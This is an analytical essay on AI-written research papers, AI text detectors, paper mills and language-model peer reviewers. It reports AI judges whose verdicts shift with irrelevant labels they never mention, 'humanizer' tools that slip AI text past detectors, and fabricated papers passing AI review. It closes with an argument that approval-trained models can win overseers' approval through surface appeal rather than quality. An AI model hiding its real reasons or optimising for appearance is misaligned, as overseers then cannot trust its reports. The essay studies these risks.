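Desai and colleagues also found that general-purpose language models can now identify AI-written text without special training. They gave each model one document and asked who had written it, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97%, with a single false alarm. When asked separately who had come up with the ideas, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time on a smaller sample, averaged over four combinations of human and AI prose and ideas. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 54%, barely better than guessing. A model that can identify the source of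 an idea may still be unable to judge whether the idea is any good.

### Edited and disguised text

Results are much less tidy when people and AI both contribute to a text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts and had a language model produce three new versions of each. Two were polished versions of the original, and the third was a new abstract written from the article. They then put everything through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. For the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015, before authors had such models, the detectors flagged these shares:

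| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished, using the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
| Polished, using the article too | 80% | 45% |
| Newly written from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All three AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Whether the 64% in the second row is good or bad depends on the journal's rules. If the journal bans all AI editing, Pangram missed 36% of the violations, but if the journal allows polishing, Pangram had a 64% false alarm rate. In either case, Pangram's output doesn't show whether the abstract describes its article correctly.

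The last row is the most serious for anyone who relies on these tools to catch fraud. The detectors nearly always miss a cheat who runs generated text through a humanizer, yet they may flag an honest author who polishes a paragraph. Karr and colleagues tested only one humanizer, and newer versions of the detectors may resist it better. They also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense, so some may have escaped detection because the humanizer made them worse.

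Pangram flagged 15% of original abstracts from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. These flags could be false alarms or signs of undisclosed AI use. The rates varied widely between fields, with Pangram flagging 27% of abstracts in theology and 2% in chemistry. The detectors may sometimes mistake a learned style for AI, since scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary. But style is unlikely to explain everything, because the detectors flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015. AI editing by the authors probably accounts for many of the flags.

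Detectors also produce conflicting results on real-world text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI. The two detectors' labels differed on 118 articles. Pangram labelled 108 of these as AI and GPTZero labelled them as human. This fits GPTZero's higher miss rate in the table, but it could also mean that Pangram had more false alarms.

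The false alarm rate also depends on how people treat uncertain results. Both detectors can label a text "mixed". On university admissions essays, false alarms were very rare when only the label "AI" counted, but much more common when "mixed" counted too. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common if users also accepted low-confidence verdicts.

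### What a perfect detector would miss

For SCIgen, knowing the origin of a paper was enough to reject it, because everything the program writes is nonsense. This isn't true of language models. Suppose that AI wrote 500 of 1,000 submissions, and that 20% of those are unsound, compared with 10% of the ones that people wrote. A journal has a detector that never makes a mistake about who wrote a paper, and it rejects everything by AI:

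| | Unsound | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, so rejected | 100 | 400 |
| Human-written, so kept | 50 | 450 |

When used to find unsound papers, this perfect detector misses 50 of 150 (33%) and wrongly flags 400 of the 850 sound ones (47%). Improving the detector can't help, because it already makes no errors in detecting what it was designed to detect.

arXiv's current policy uses narrower evidence. Since 2026 it has suspended authors for a year if a paper contains clear signs that nobody checked a model's output. Examples are references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv's reasoning, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, is that after such a sign "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a better reason for rejection than AI authorship alone, because an author who left in a note about missing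 numbers evidently didn't read the paper carefully. But the absence of such signs is weak evidence that anyone checked, as deleting a stray note takes a few seconds.

arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and has trouble keeping its tools up to date. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the hard part isn't finding tools but testing and installing them, because of their "short useful lifetime" as AI changes and authors adapt.

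Labbé has also worked on Seek & Blastn, a tool that tests claims directly. Genetics papers often list short DNA sequences and state which gene each one targets, or that a control sequence targets none. The tool extracts each sequence with its stated purpose, looks the sequence up in a genetic database and compares the two. In an example from Labbé's slides, it finds that a control sequence described in a paper as having no match in the mammalian genome matches a gene called NOB1. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the paper or how well it reads, but it only works for statements about DNA sequences.

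## What gets past reviewers now that language models write papers?

Unlike SCIgen, language models usually write sentences that make sense, so their papers contain claims that someone could test. If a model writes that a new training method raised accuracy from 81% to 84%, any specialist will understand the claim, but it may be false because nobody ran the experiment or the experiment gave a different result.

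To find a fault in a paper written by a language model, a reviewer often has to look outside the text, for example by searching for a reference or running the code. That takes much longer than noticing that a sentence is meaningless, and a reviewer who has checked one claim still knows little about the next.

### A generated paper at an ICLR workshop

The AI Scientist uses language models to think of a research idea, write and run the code for an experiment, and write up the results. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe sending three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning that welcomed negative results. The workshop's organisers and ICLR's leadership had agreed to the test. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and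 they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand. Sakana AI, the company that led the project, pointed out that the organisers had skipped their own final assessment and could in theory have rejected the paper. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

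This paper reported real experiments and was not nonsense. The system had trained small neural networks on made-up arithmetic problems to test whether a change to the training would help them handle new combinations of familiar parts. The change penalised a network for representing neighbouring symbols very differently. The paper accurately reported that the change didn't help.

The team also reviewed the paper themselves. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, list the faults they found, which include these:

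| Fault | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| A caption misinterprets the curve in its figure | Compare the caption with the figure |
| A figure shows one model clearly beating another, contrary to the text | Compare the figure with the text |
| The paper cites a 2016 textbook for a type of network that two other researchers introduced in 1997 | Know the field, or look it up |
| About 57% of the data overlaps between training and testing | Examine the code |

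The first two faults resemble the one in John Bohannon's lichen paper, where a graph contradicted its caption. The AI Scientist includes a model that compares figures with captions, but that check also missed the mistake.

Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews, and neither review mentions any of these faults. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 was fairly confident, but described the penalty as acting on the network's "hidden state", its running memory, when it acted on the representations of the input symbols. Yamada and colleagues had noticed that the paper's wording could mislead readers in this way. The other reviewer chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper", and still recommended acceptance. Both asked for further experiments, which was reasonable but didn't require checking the existing ones.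 Both had evidently read the paper and still missed its faults.

The overlap is probably the most serious fault, because a fair test uses only problems that the network hasn't seen. Suppose that 57% of the test problems had also appeared in training, and that the network had memorised all of those. If it solved 40% of the new problems, its score would be:

0.57 + 0.43 × 0.40 = 74%

A better method that solved 60% of the new problems would score 83%, so a real improvement of 20 points would show up as only 9. An experiment like this could easily miss a benefit, which is a problem when the paper's main result is that the method had none. Yamada and colleagues nevertheless considered the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for a workshop.

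The workshop was not a very demanding test, since it accepted 70% of submissions. If each of three papers independently had a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would be accepted is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. ICLR's main conference accepted 32% that year, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for it.

The team picked three of the system's roughly 40 ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each without editing it. Yamada and colleagues explain that they wanted to know whether the system could get one paper through review, not how often it could. The result is from early 2025, and a current system would probably do better, since Lu and colleagues found that papers written by newer models scored higher with their automated reviewer.

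### References to papers that don't exist

Finding the overlap in the data required someone who could read the code. An invented reference is much easier to find, because anyone can search for the title. This makes invented references unusually informative about reviewing, since reviewers who miss one probably didn't check.

GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI text, searched for invented references in 4,841 papers accepted by the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which is as prestigious as ICLR. It found at least 100, as Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. A month earlier, the company had found 50 in papers under review for ICLR 2026.

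According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero flagged suspicious references with a program and had staff check them by hand, much as ICLR did. The 100 references came from 53 papers, 1.1% of those scanned, though The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports 51 papers. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper.

GPTZero sells the program it used, so it had a reason to find many invented references. *Compound Deception* reuses the company's data, so it can't confirm the result. But university researchers have found the same problem at other conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops, and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those came from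 the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, where more than 100 were in the main programme or its companion volume, *Findings*.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) did a similar count for research on computing education and confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. One of them credited a 2023 paper to several prominent scholars who had published nothing together that year. At SIGCSE TS, the only conference with proceedings from both years in the data, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. A program had flagged 464 references as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed only about 6% of them as invented. They were cautious, and some of the rest may also have been invented, but a count based on the program's flags alone would have been far too high. ICLR's insistence on human checks before it rejected a paper therefore seems sensible.

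It isn't obvious that every reviewer of those 53 NeurIPS papers was careless. Imagine a paper with 50 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer who looks up five at random. The chance that all five are genuine is:

(45 × 44) / (50 × 49) = 81%

Even if four reviewers each did this independently, all four would miss both invented references 43% of the time. Looking up all 50 references would catch them, but it is tedious, and few reviewers would consider it the best use of their time. Some authors may also have added invented references to the final version, after acceptance. That can't explain the 50 invented references at ICLR, because those papers were still under review.

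arXiv treats an invented reference as one reason to distrust a whole paper, but the results may still be right. An author might have done the experiments properly and asked a model to tidy up the bibliography.

### Authorship for sale

Invented references are usually a sign of careless use of a language model. Deliberate fraud has also continued on a large scale, much of it through paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) collected advertisements from more than 200 social media channels and searched for the advertised titles in IEEE conference proceedings. Their first version, in April 2026, identified 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings, and the updated study has 2,062 in 366.

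Authorship is sold quite openly. *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (李, 2026), a report for China Science Daily, describes a Facebook advertisement that offered first authorship of a paper on managing soil fertility for about $87, or fifth for $64. At some of the conferences, up to 73% of papers had exactly six authors. Anna Abalkina suspects that buyers don't want to be seventh author because IEEE's web pages may not display the seventh name.

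The advertisements listed 4,407 titles, so 47% of them turned up in IEEE proceedings. This percentage doesn't measure the share of sold papers that reviewers missed, because some of the other papers may have appeared elsewhere or under new titles, and some may never have been submitted. In an interview with Berroir (2026), *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés*, Yagmur Ozturk, one of the researchers, also mentions advertisements for papers that conferences had already accepted. Reviewers of those papers could have done their job well and still not known about the sale, because it came later.

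Ozturk says the papers look serious at first glance, but that a close reading soon reveals generic content, irrelevant examples and graphs that add no information. This may mean that few people read them closely before accepting them. But Ozturk knew before reading the papers that someone had advertised them, and faults are easier to see when you expect them.

It's also unclear who was responsible for checking the papers. The IEEE often only sponsors a conference, while a local organiser handles the submissions and reviews and sends the IEEE the finished papers. 李 reports that the IEEE can audit the reviewing but usually does so only after a problem comes up. Sometimes an editor is part of the fraud, and then better reviewers would be little help. *BuyTheBy* (2026), which introduces a collection of 18,710 paper-mill advertisements, cites a case in which an editor was offered $3,000 for every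 paper from one mill that the journal accepted.

The suspect papers were heavily concentrated, as the SCIgen papers were. The IEEE retracted about 1,400 papers in October 2026, which it said were less than 0.06% of its conference publications over six years, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*. But advertised papers made up 23.5% of the proceedings at the worst-affected conference.

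The IEEE acted much more thoroughly than publishers had with SCIgen papers, only 5% of which had been formally retracted by 2021. *创纪录的撤稿* (王, 2026) reports that the IEEE had retracted 1,622 of the 2,062 papers, or 79%, by early November 2026. In its notices for the October batch, the IEEE also explained that the papers may have been sold. That reason concerns the authors, so readers still can't tell whether the results are false.

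A sale also doesn't reveal how the paper was written. Abalkina and colleagues matched titles, not writing styles, and the advertisements they used go back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Schneider Shorts of 1 May 2026*, a blog post on research fraud (Schneider, 2026), gives examples from an author who appears often in the data. In one paper, every figure had already been published in one of four unrelated works. Others contain tortured phrases such as "counterfeit neural network" and "machines getting to know", which synonym software probably produced. Language models may well have written some of the newer papers, but Abalkina and colleagues didn't measure how many.

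### Why origin is a poor guide to soundness

A ban on machine-written papers would have required a conference to reject the AI Scientist's paper, which honestly reported a failed idea, but would have allowed a bought paper full of stolen figures if a person had put it together. It would also exclude good work, because AI systems now produce correct and important results, including mathematical proofs that other programs have checked step by step.

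Knowing that a machine wrote a paper could still be useful evidence, if unsound papers were much more likely to be machine-written than sound ones. How useful it is depends on what honest authors do. Suppose that 10% of submissions are unsound, and that AI wrote half of those but only 5% of the sound ones. The chance that an AI-written paper is unsound is then:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%

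Now suppose AI becomes popular with everyone and writes 90% of the unsound papers and 60% of the sound ones:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

In this invented example, papers are no worse than before and the detector may be perfect, but flagging a paper as AI-written now raises the probability that it is unsound only from 10% to 14%. Honest authors do seem to be using AI more in their writing. NeurIPS ran the detector Pangram on submissions to its evaluations and datasets track. The number of papers that Pangram scored as at least 90% AI increased more than tenfold between 2025 and 2026, and it is unlikely that all their authors were cheating.

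A better argument for restricting machine-written papers is that reviewers' time is limited. A system that can write hundreds of papers could overwhelm reviewers even if most of the papers were sound, and Lu and colleagues list this among the risks of their own work. But limiting how many papers each author may submit would deal with much of that problem without anyone having to work out whether a person or a machine wrote each one.

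Sakana AI favours openness about AI authorship but isn't sure when reviewers should learn of it, since knowing could bias them against good work. In the workshop test, reviewers scored the papers without knowing which ones were generated. A conference could ask authors to declare their use of AI to the organisers and keep the declarations from reviewers until the scores were in. This would still depend on authors telling the truth, and people who buy their place on a paper seem unlikely to do that.

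## Do AI reviewers catch what human reviewers miss?

Language models now write a good share of the reviews as well as the papers. In November 2025, Pangram ran its AI detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports that AI wrote 21% of them (15,899) entirely and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

Pangram sells the detector, but the figure is believable. When Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022 as a control, it never mistook a human review for a fully AI-generated one. NeurIPS says internal and external audits put Pangram's false alarm rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, fewer than 80 of the 15,899 would be false alarms.

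ICLR papers received about four reviews each. If the 21% of reviews written by AI were spread at random, 61% of papers (1 − 0.79⁴) had at least one, and 0.2% (0.21⁴), or a few dozen papers, had only AI-written reviews.

ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it wrote. They could use one to fix spelling and grammar, but having it write the entire review could break the conference's code of ethics. A reviewer who does that may never have opened the paper, and an editor will struggle to notice. The referee who asked for proofs of numbered theorems in Nate Eldredge's Mathgen paper had evidently looked at the body of the paper. A model can now produce comments like that in seconds, so they are no longer good evidence that a person read the paper.

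### The AAAI trial

In late 2025, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, another large meeting, officially gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations, so people still made every decision.

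The system converted each paper to text and prompted a model five times, about the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and wrote a final version.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, and their biggest lead, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents rated them worse than human reviews for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

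The survey probably makes the AI reviews look better than they were. Respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors also liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, and they had a reason to, since an AI review had no score and couldn't get their paper rejected.

The committee members' answers are more informative. About 47% agreed that the AI review had raised a concern that a human would have had trouble catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the review had changed their view of the paper. Some of the concerns may have been too minor to matter, but identifying a serious fault doesn't help if the people deciding on the paper don't act on it.

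In January 2026, before its submission deadline, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google AI tool on about 4,500 papers and did not share it with reviewers. This is a fairly safe use of an imperfect checker because authors can ignore false alarms, and reviewers still have a chance to catch errors the tool misses.

### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also measured how often their system missed errors. They had a language model edit the source of papers AAAI had already accepted, producing 783 versions with one damaging error each. The system reviewed every version, and another model judged whether the review had identified the error. For comparison, the team requested reviews with a single prompt.

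| Kind of planted error | Papers | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system therefore had a miss rate of 36%. In the three medical experiments with planted errors, human reviewers missed 66% to 75% of the errors. This gap is the best evidence that AI reviewers catch what people miss, and it is large enough to take seriously.

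The comparison is unfair, though, because the medical reviewers had papers with eight to ten major errors and may have stopped listing them after a few, whereas AAAI's system had only one planted error to find in each paper. A language model invented the errors in AAAI's test and another marked the answers, so the test may favour mistakes that language models easily recognise. The original papers were also already public, so the system could have seen the correct versions.

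The missing false alarm rate is a bigger problem. Biswas and colleagues counted the planted errors the system found, but the 64% includes no penalty for wrong objections. Survey respondents complained that the AI reviews were long and full of nitpicks, and a review that raises 30 objections is more likely to include the right one than a review that raises five.

The system did worst on significance errors, partly because it left out some that it had already found. The stage that looked specifically at significance found 82 of the 154 errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were lost when the system condensed its notes into a review. Survey respondents noticed a similar weakness, complaining most often in their written comments that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly.

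### Scores that are too high

AAAI left scores out of its AI reviews, and tests of other models suggest that this was wise. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared scores from nine models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, with the scores that human reviewers had posted on the website OpenReview. The models were given the full text of each paper and scored it from 1 to 10. Their averages ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, typically 3 to 5 points above the human scores. The models' stated confidence was also high, between 8 and 9 out of 10, whether or not their scores were close to the human ones.

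Akella and colleagues found that the models were off by about 0.6 to 1.0 points on average on papers that people had rated 7 or higher, and by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower. But a program that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce nearly the same pattern, since it would be close on the good papers and at least 5 points off on the bad ones. So the small errors on good papers are poor evidence that the models recognised quality.

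The models also agreed little with human reviewers about which papers were better, which is harder to fix than generous scoring. If a model added four points to every paper, an editor could raise the pass mark by four, but that only works if the model ranks papers in a sensible order. When five of the models judged papers from the title, keywords and abstract, the highest correlation with human scores was about 0.15, so the models' scores accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in the human ones. This comparison is rather harsh because the human reviewers had seen the whole paper, but giving the models the full text didn't bring their scores much closer.

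ICLR reviews show the same tendency. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He concludes that reviewers were taking their judgments from the model, because using it only to reword their own opinions would have left the average score unchanged. That may be right, but reviewers who use AI to save effort might also be more lenient to begin with. Comparing human and AI-written reviews of the same papers would at least rule out the possibility that the AI-written reviews covered better papers.

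AI reviewers may be lenient because they learn from a literature that mostly reports successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers in which the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999. A model trained on such papers may be bad at recognizing a failed experiment. Lee proposes experiments to test this but hasn't run them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, still lists coherent but lenient reviews among the field's problems.

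### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on fabricated papers. They had GPT-5 write papers with invented results from experiments that nobody had run, then gave them to three OpenAI models from April 2025 to review: o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Each paper's score was the average of the three models' scores.

To allow for generous scoring, the team had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They set the pass mark at 7, which gave those submissions a pass rate closest to ICLR's own acceptance rate of 32%. Of the six groups of fabricated papers, even the least successful passed about as often as real submissions, at 32%. The most successful group had a pass rate of 67%, and the average was 47%.

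The team also tried an easier pass mark of 6.67, chosen so that real papers at or above it had at least an even chance of acceptance by ICLR. Between 49% and 82% of the fabricated papers reached it, depending on the group, and the average was 64%. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the 82%, which is the result for the most successful group.

Lowering the pass mark from an average of 7 to 6.67 raised the acceptance rate by 15 to 18 percentage points in every group. Each reviewer gives a whole number, so the two marks differ by only one point from one reviewer. Many papers must have been at this boundary, where one point changes the decision. Jiang and colleagues note that a model's output can vary even when it reviews the same paper again, so chance may have decided some of these cases.

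Depending on the group, at least one AI reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of papers. Nearly all these concerns came from o3, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 raised them for fewer than one paper in ten. But when o3 raised a concern, it still gave the paper a passing score 26% to 52% of the time, depending on the group. o4-mini did so 50% to 100% of the time, though those rates are based on a handful of papers.

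In John Bohannon's sting, some journals also accepted his paper after a reviewer objected, but an editor made that decision. Here, the same model raised the objection and gave the passing score in the same review. Conference organizers who read only the scores would miss the objection.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check for fabrication as part of the review. They used 100 papers, half real ICLR submissions and half fabricated. The share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter pass mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures seem to cover both real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. Still, acceptances should have fallen if the concerns had influenced the scores.

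The team also had the models label each paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, either as part of a review or as their only task:

| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, with a review | 82% | 45% |
| o3, label only | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini, with a review | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini, label only | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, with a review | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, label only | 24% | 12% |

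When labelling was its only task, o3 missed only 2% of the fabricated papers, but it also flagged 84% of the real ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a paper was fabricated. o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones in both tasks.

The most useful result came from o3 when it also wrote a review. It missed 18% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. If a conference used it on 1,000 submissions, 50 of them fabricated, it would catch 41 of those and flag about 427 honest papers, so only one flag in 11 would be right. Some of the real papers may also have contained unsupported claims, which would make the true false alarm rate a little lower, but probably not low enough to make the method practical.

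These reviewers read each paper once and, unlike AAAI's system, couldn't run code or search the literature. The models are also more than a year and a half old, and newer ones are much better, so the percentages aren't good estimates for a system built today. They are more relevant to the ICLR reviews written in 2025, many presumably by reviewers who gave the paper to a chatbot and asked for an opinion.

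### Influences that the review doesn't mention

If an AI reviewer gave its real reasons for a verdict, an editor could at least discount the bad ones. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether models give their real reasons, using six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They showed each model two texts and asked which was better and why. Each text carried a made-up label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The team then swapped only the labels and asked again.

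With answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled with the newer date. With short pieces of creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. Neither model ever mentioned the date in its explanations. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, cited the date in about half of their explanations for factual answers, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points.

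Preferring newer answers to factual questions is partly justified, because old answers go out of date, but in creative writing the date is no evidence of quality. The models also preferred texts attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unspecified human, and texts attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model. These effects were smaller, around 6 points for GPT-4o on factual answers, but the models almost never mentioned them either.

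The experiment on the "Einstein effect" showed that people defer to labels too. Conferences that hide authors' names from human reviewers already prevent some of this deference, and they could hide the names from AI reviewers as well.

Marioriyad and colleagues used only 100 pairs of answers and 100 pairs of stories, and no papers. Other researchers reported in June 2026 that just rewording a paper's abstract can raise the score it gets from an AI reviewer. In both cases, an editor who reads only the review cannot tell what influenced the verdict.

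### Judging research proposals

Most of these tests used planted errors or made-up papers, so the right answer was known. Reviewers also have to judge whether research is worth doing, a question with no known right answer. In *TASTE*, Anthropic researchers and a member of the company's fellowship programme tested this judgement (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). They asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

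Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores, which left 92 pairs. Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

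With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about 10 points of 50%. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. So Fable 5's score alone doesn't prove that it has this kind of judgement. Its improvement with more room to reason is better evidence. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and by the same 12 points in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time.

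Baig and colleagues identified two problems with the models' judgments. First, swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. These models are much newer than the ones Marioriyad and colleagues tested, so irrelevant details still affect recent models. Second, the models judged proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on that.

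The second habit seems to have lowered Fable 5's accuracy considerably. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions but only 60% of all pairs, so it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. At least some of the gap between models and people therefore comes from models emphasizing the wrong thing, which a better set-up can reduce.

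The human figure of 77% also needs some care, because before discussion and filtering the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When the team posted *TASTE* on LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to discuss their choices and the models hadn't. One of the team replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought that neither side had had enough time, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

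Models that do well on other tasks don't seem to be much better at judging research proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Either such models are poor at judging proposals, or they apply different criteria from researchers. The test can't distinguish between the two, because it measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded.

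The AAAI results also suggest that AI reviewers are worse at judging importance than at spotting mistakes, since the system found 76% of the planted errors in correctness and 45% of those in significance. An editor therefore has better reason to rely on an AI reviewer to check a calculation than to decide whether a paper should be accepted.

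## What do these failures imply for people who oversee AI?

People who rely on AI increasingly approve work that they couldn't have produced and can't fully check. The history of generated nonsense suggests that they will often get it wrong, by an argument from analogy:

1. Reviewers who only partly understood papers approved some bad ones because of their surface features.
2. People who judge the output of advanced AI will only partly understand it.
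3. They will therefore approve bad output that looks good.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because overseers may have ways of checking that reviewers lacked. The problem could also be worse than the argument suggests, because companies train their models to get human approval, while nobody adjusted SCIgen to please reviewers.

### What reviewers and overseers know

Generated papers are weaker evidence for premise 1 than they seem. Many were probably accepted without anyone reading them, and hoaxers mostly chose venues they already distrusted. The better evidence is that reviewers at respectable medical journals missed about seven in ten planted errors. But a reviewer can miss an error without being persuaded by the presentation, so the premise's claim about presentation relies on small experiments with obscure text, in which style or an irrelevant equation raised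 some people's opinion of a passage.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He focuses on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

| Kind of research | What an evaluator asks |
|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Did a measurable score improve? |
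| Normal science, including mathematics | Do the data fit the hypothesis? Is the proof correct? |
| Conceptual research | Does the argument hold up when people think about it? |

Carlsmith is optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of evaluating it, and much less optimistic about conceptual work. But reviewers in medicine, which is a normal science, missed most of the planted errors. If medicine has a good record, later experiments must have contributed more to it than anyone's first reading of a paper. In conceptual work, even experts may have only partial knowledge. The safety researchers in *TASTE*, for example, agreed barely more often than chance before they discussed their choices.

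*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputes premise 2 for the models available when it was published. It argues that people could still understand what those models were doing by reviewing it directly, and sometimes needed a model's help only because there was so much to read. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI work is already beyond human understanding, but a weaker one to the premise, since a reviewer with three weeks to review four papers also has partial knowledge, mostly for lack of time.

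### Choosing outputs by approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the ratings partly reflect surface features, training rewards those too.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let a rater's score be the sum of an output's quality and its surface appeal, and measure both from their averages. Suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for appeal. The expected quality of an output with score *s* is then *s* multiplied by quality's share of the total variance:

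*s* × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2*s*

An output that scores one point above average is expected to be only 0.2 points better in quality, and the other 0.8 points come from appeal. About 41% of outputs with that score are below average in quality.

Suppose a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest approval score. On average, it will score 5.6 points above the mean, with 1.1 points coming from quality and 4.5 from appeal. Choosing by approval is therefore still better than picking at random, but choosing by quality alone would have gained 2.5 points of quality. Anyone who treats all 5.6 points as quality will overestimate the gain in quality about fivefold.

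The result assumes that polish and substance are independent. Among human authors, the two probably go together, and with a correlation of 0.5 the expected gain in quality per point rises from 0.2 to 0.29. If polish comes at the expense of substance, the gain shrinks. It reaches zero at a correlation of −0.5, and below that, the outputs people like best are worse than average.

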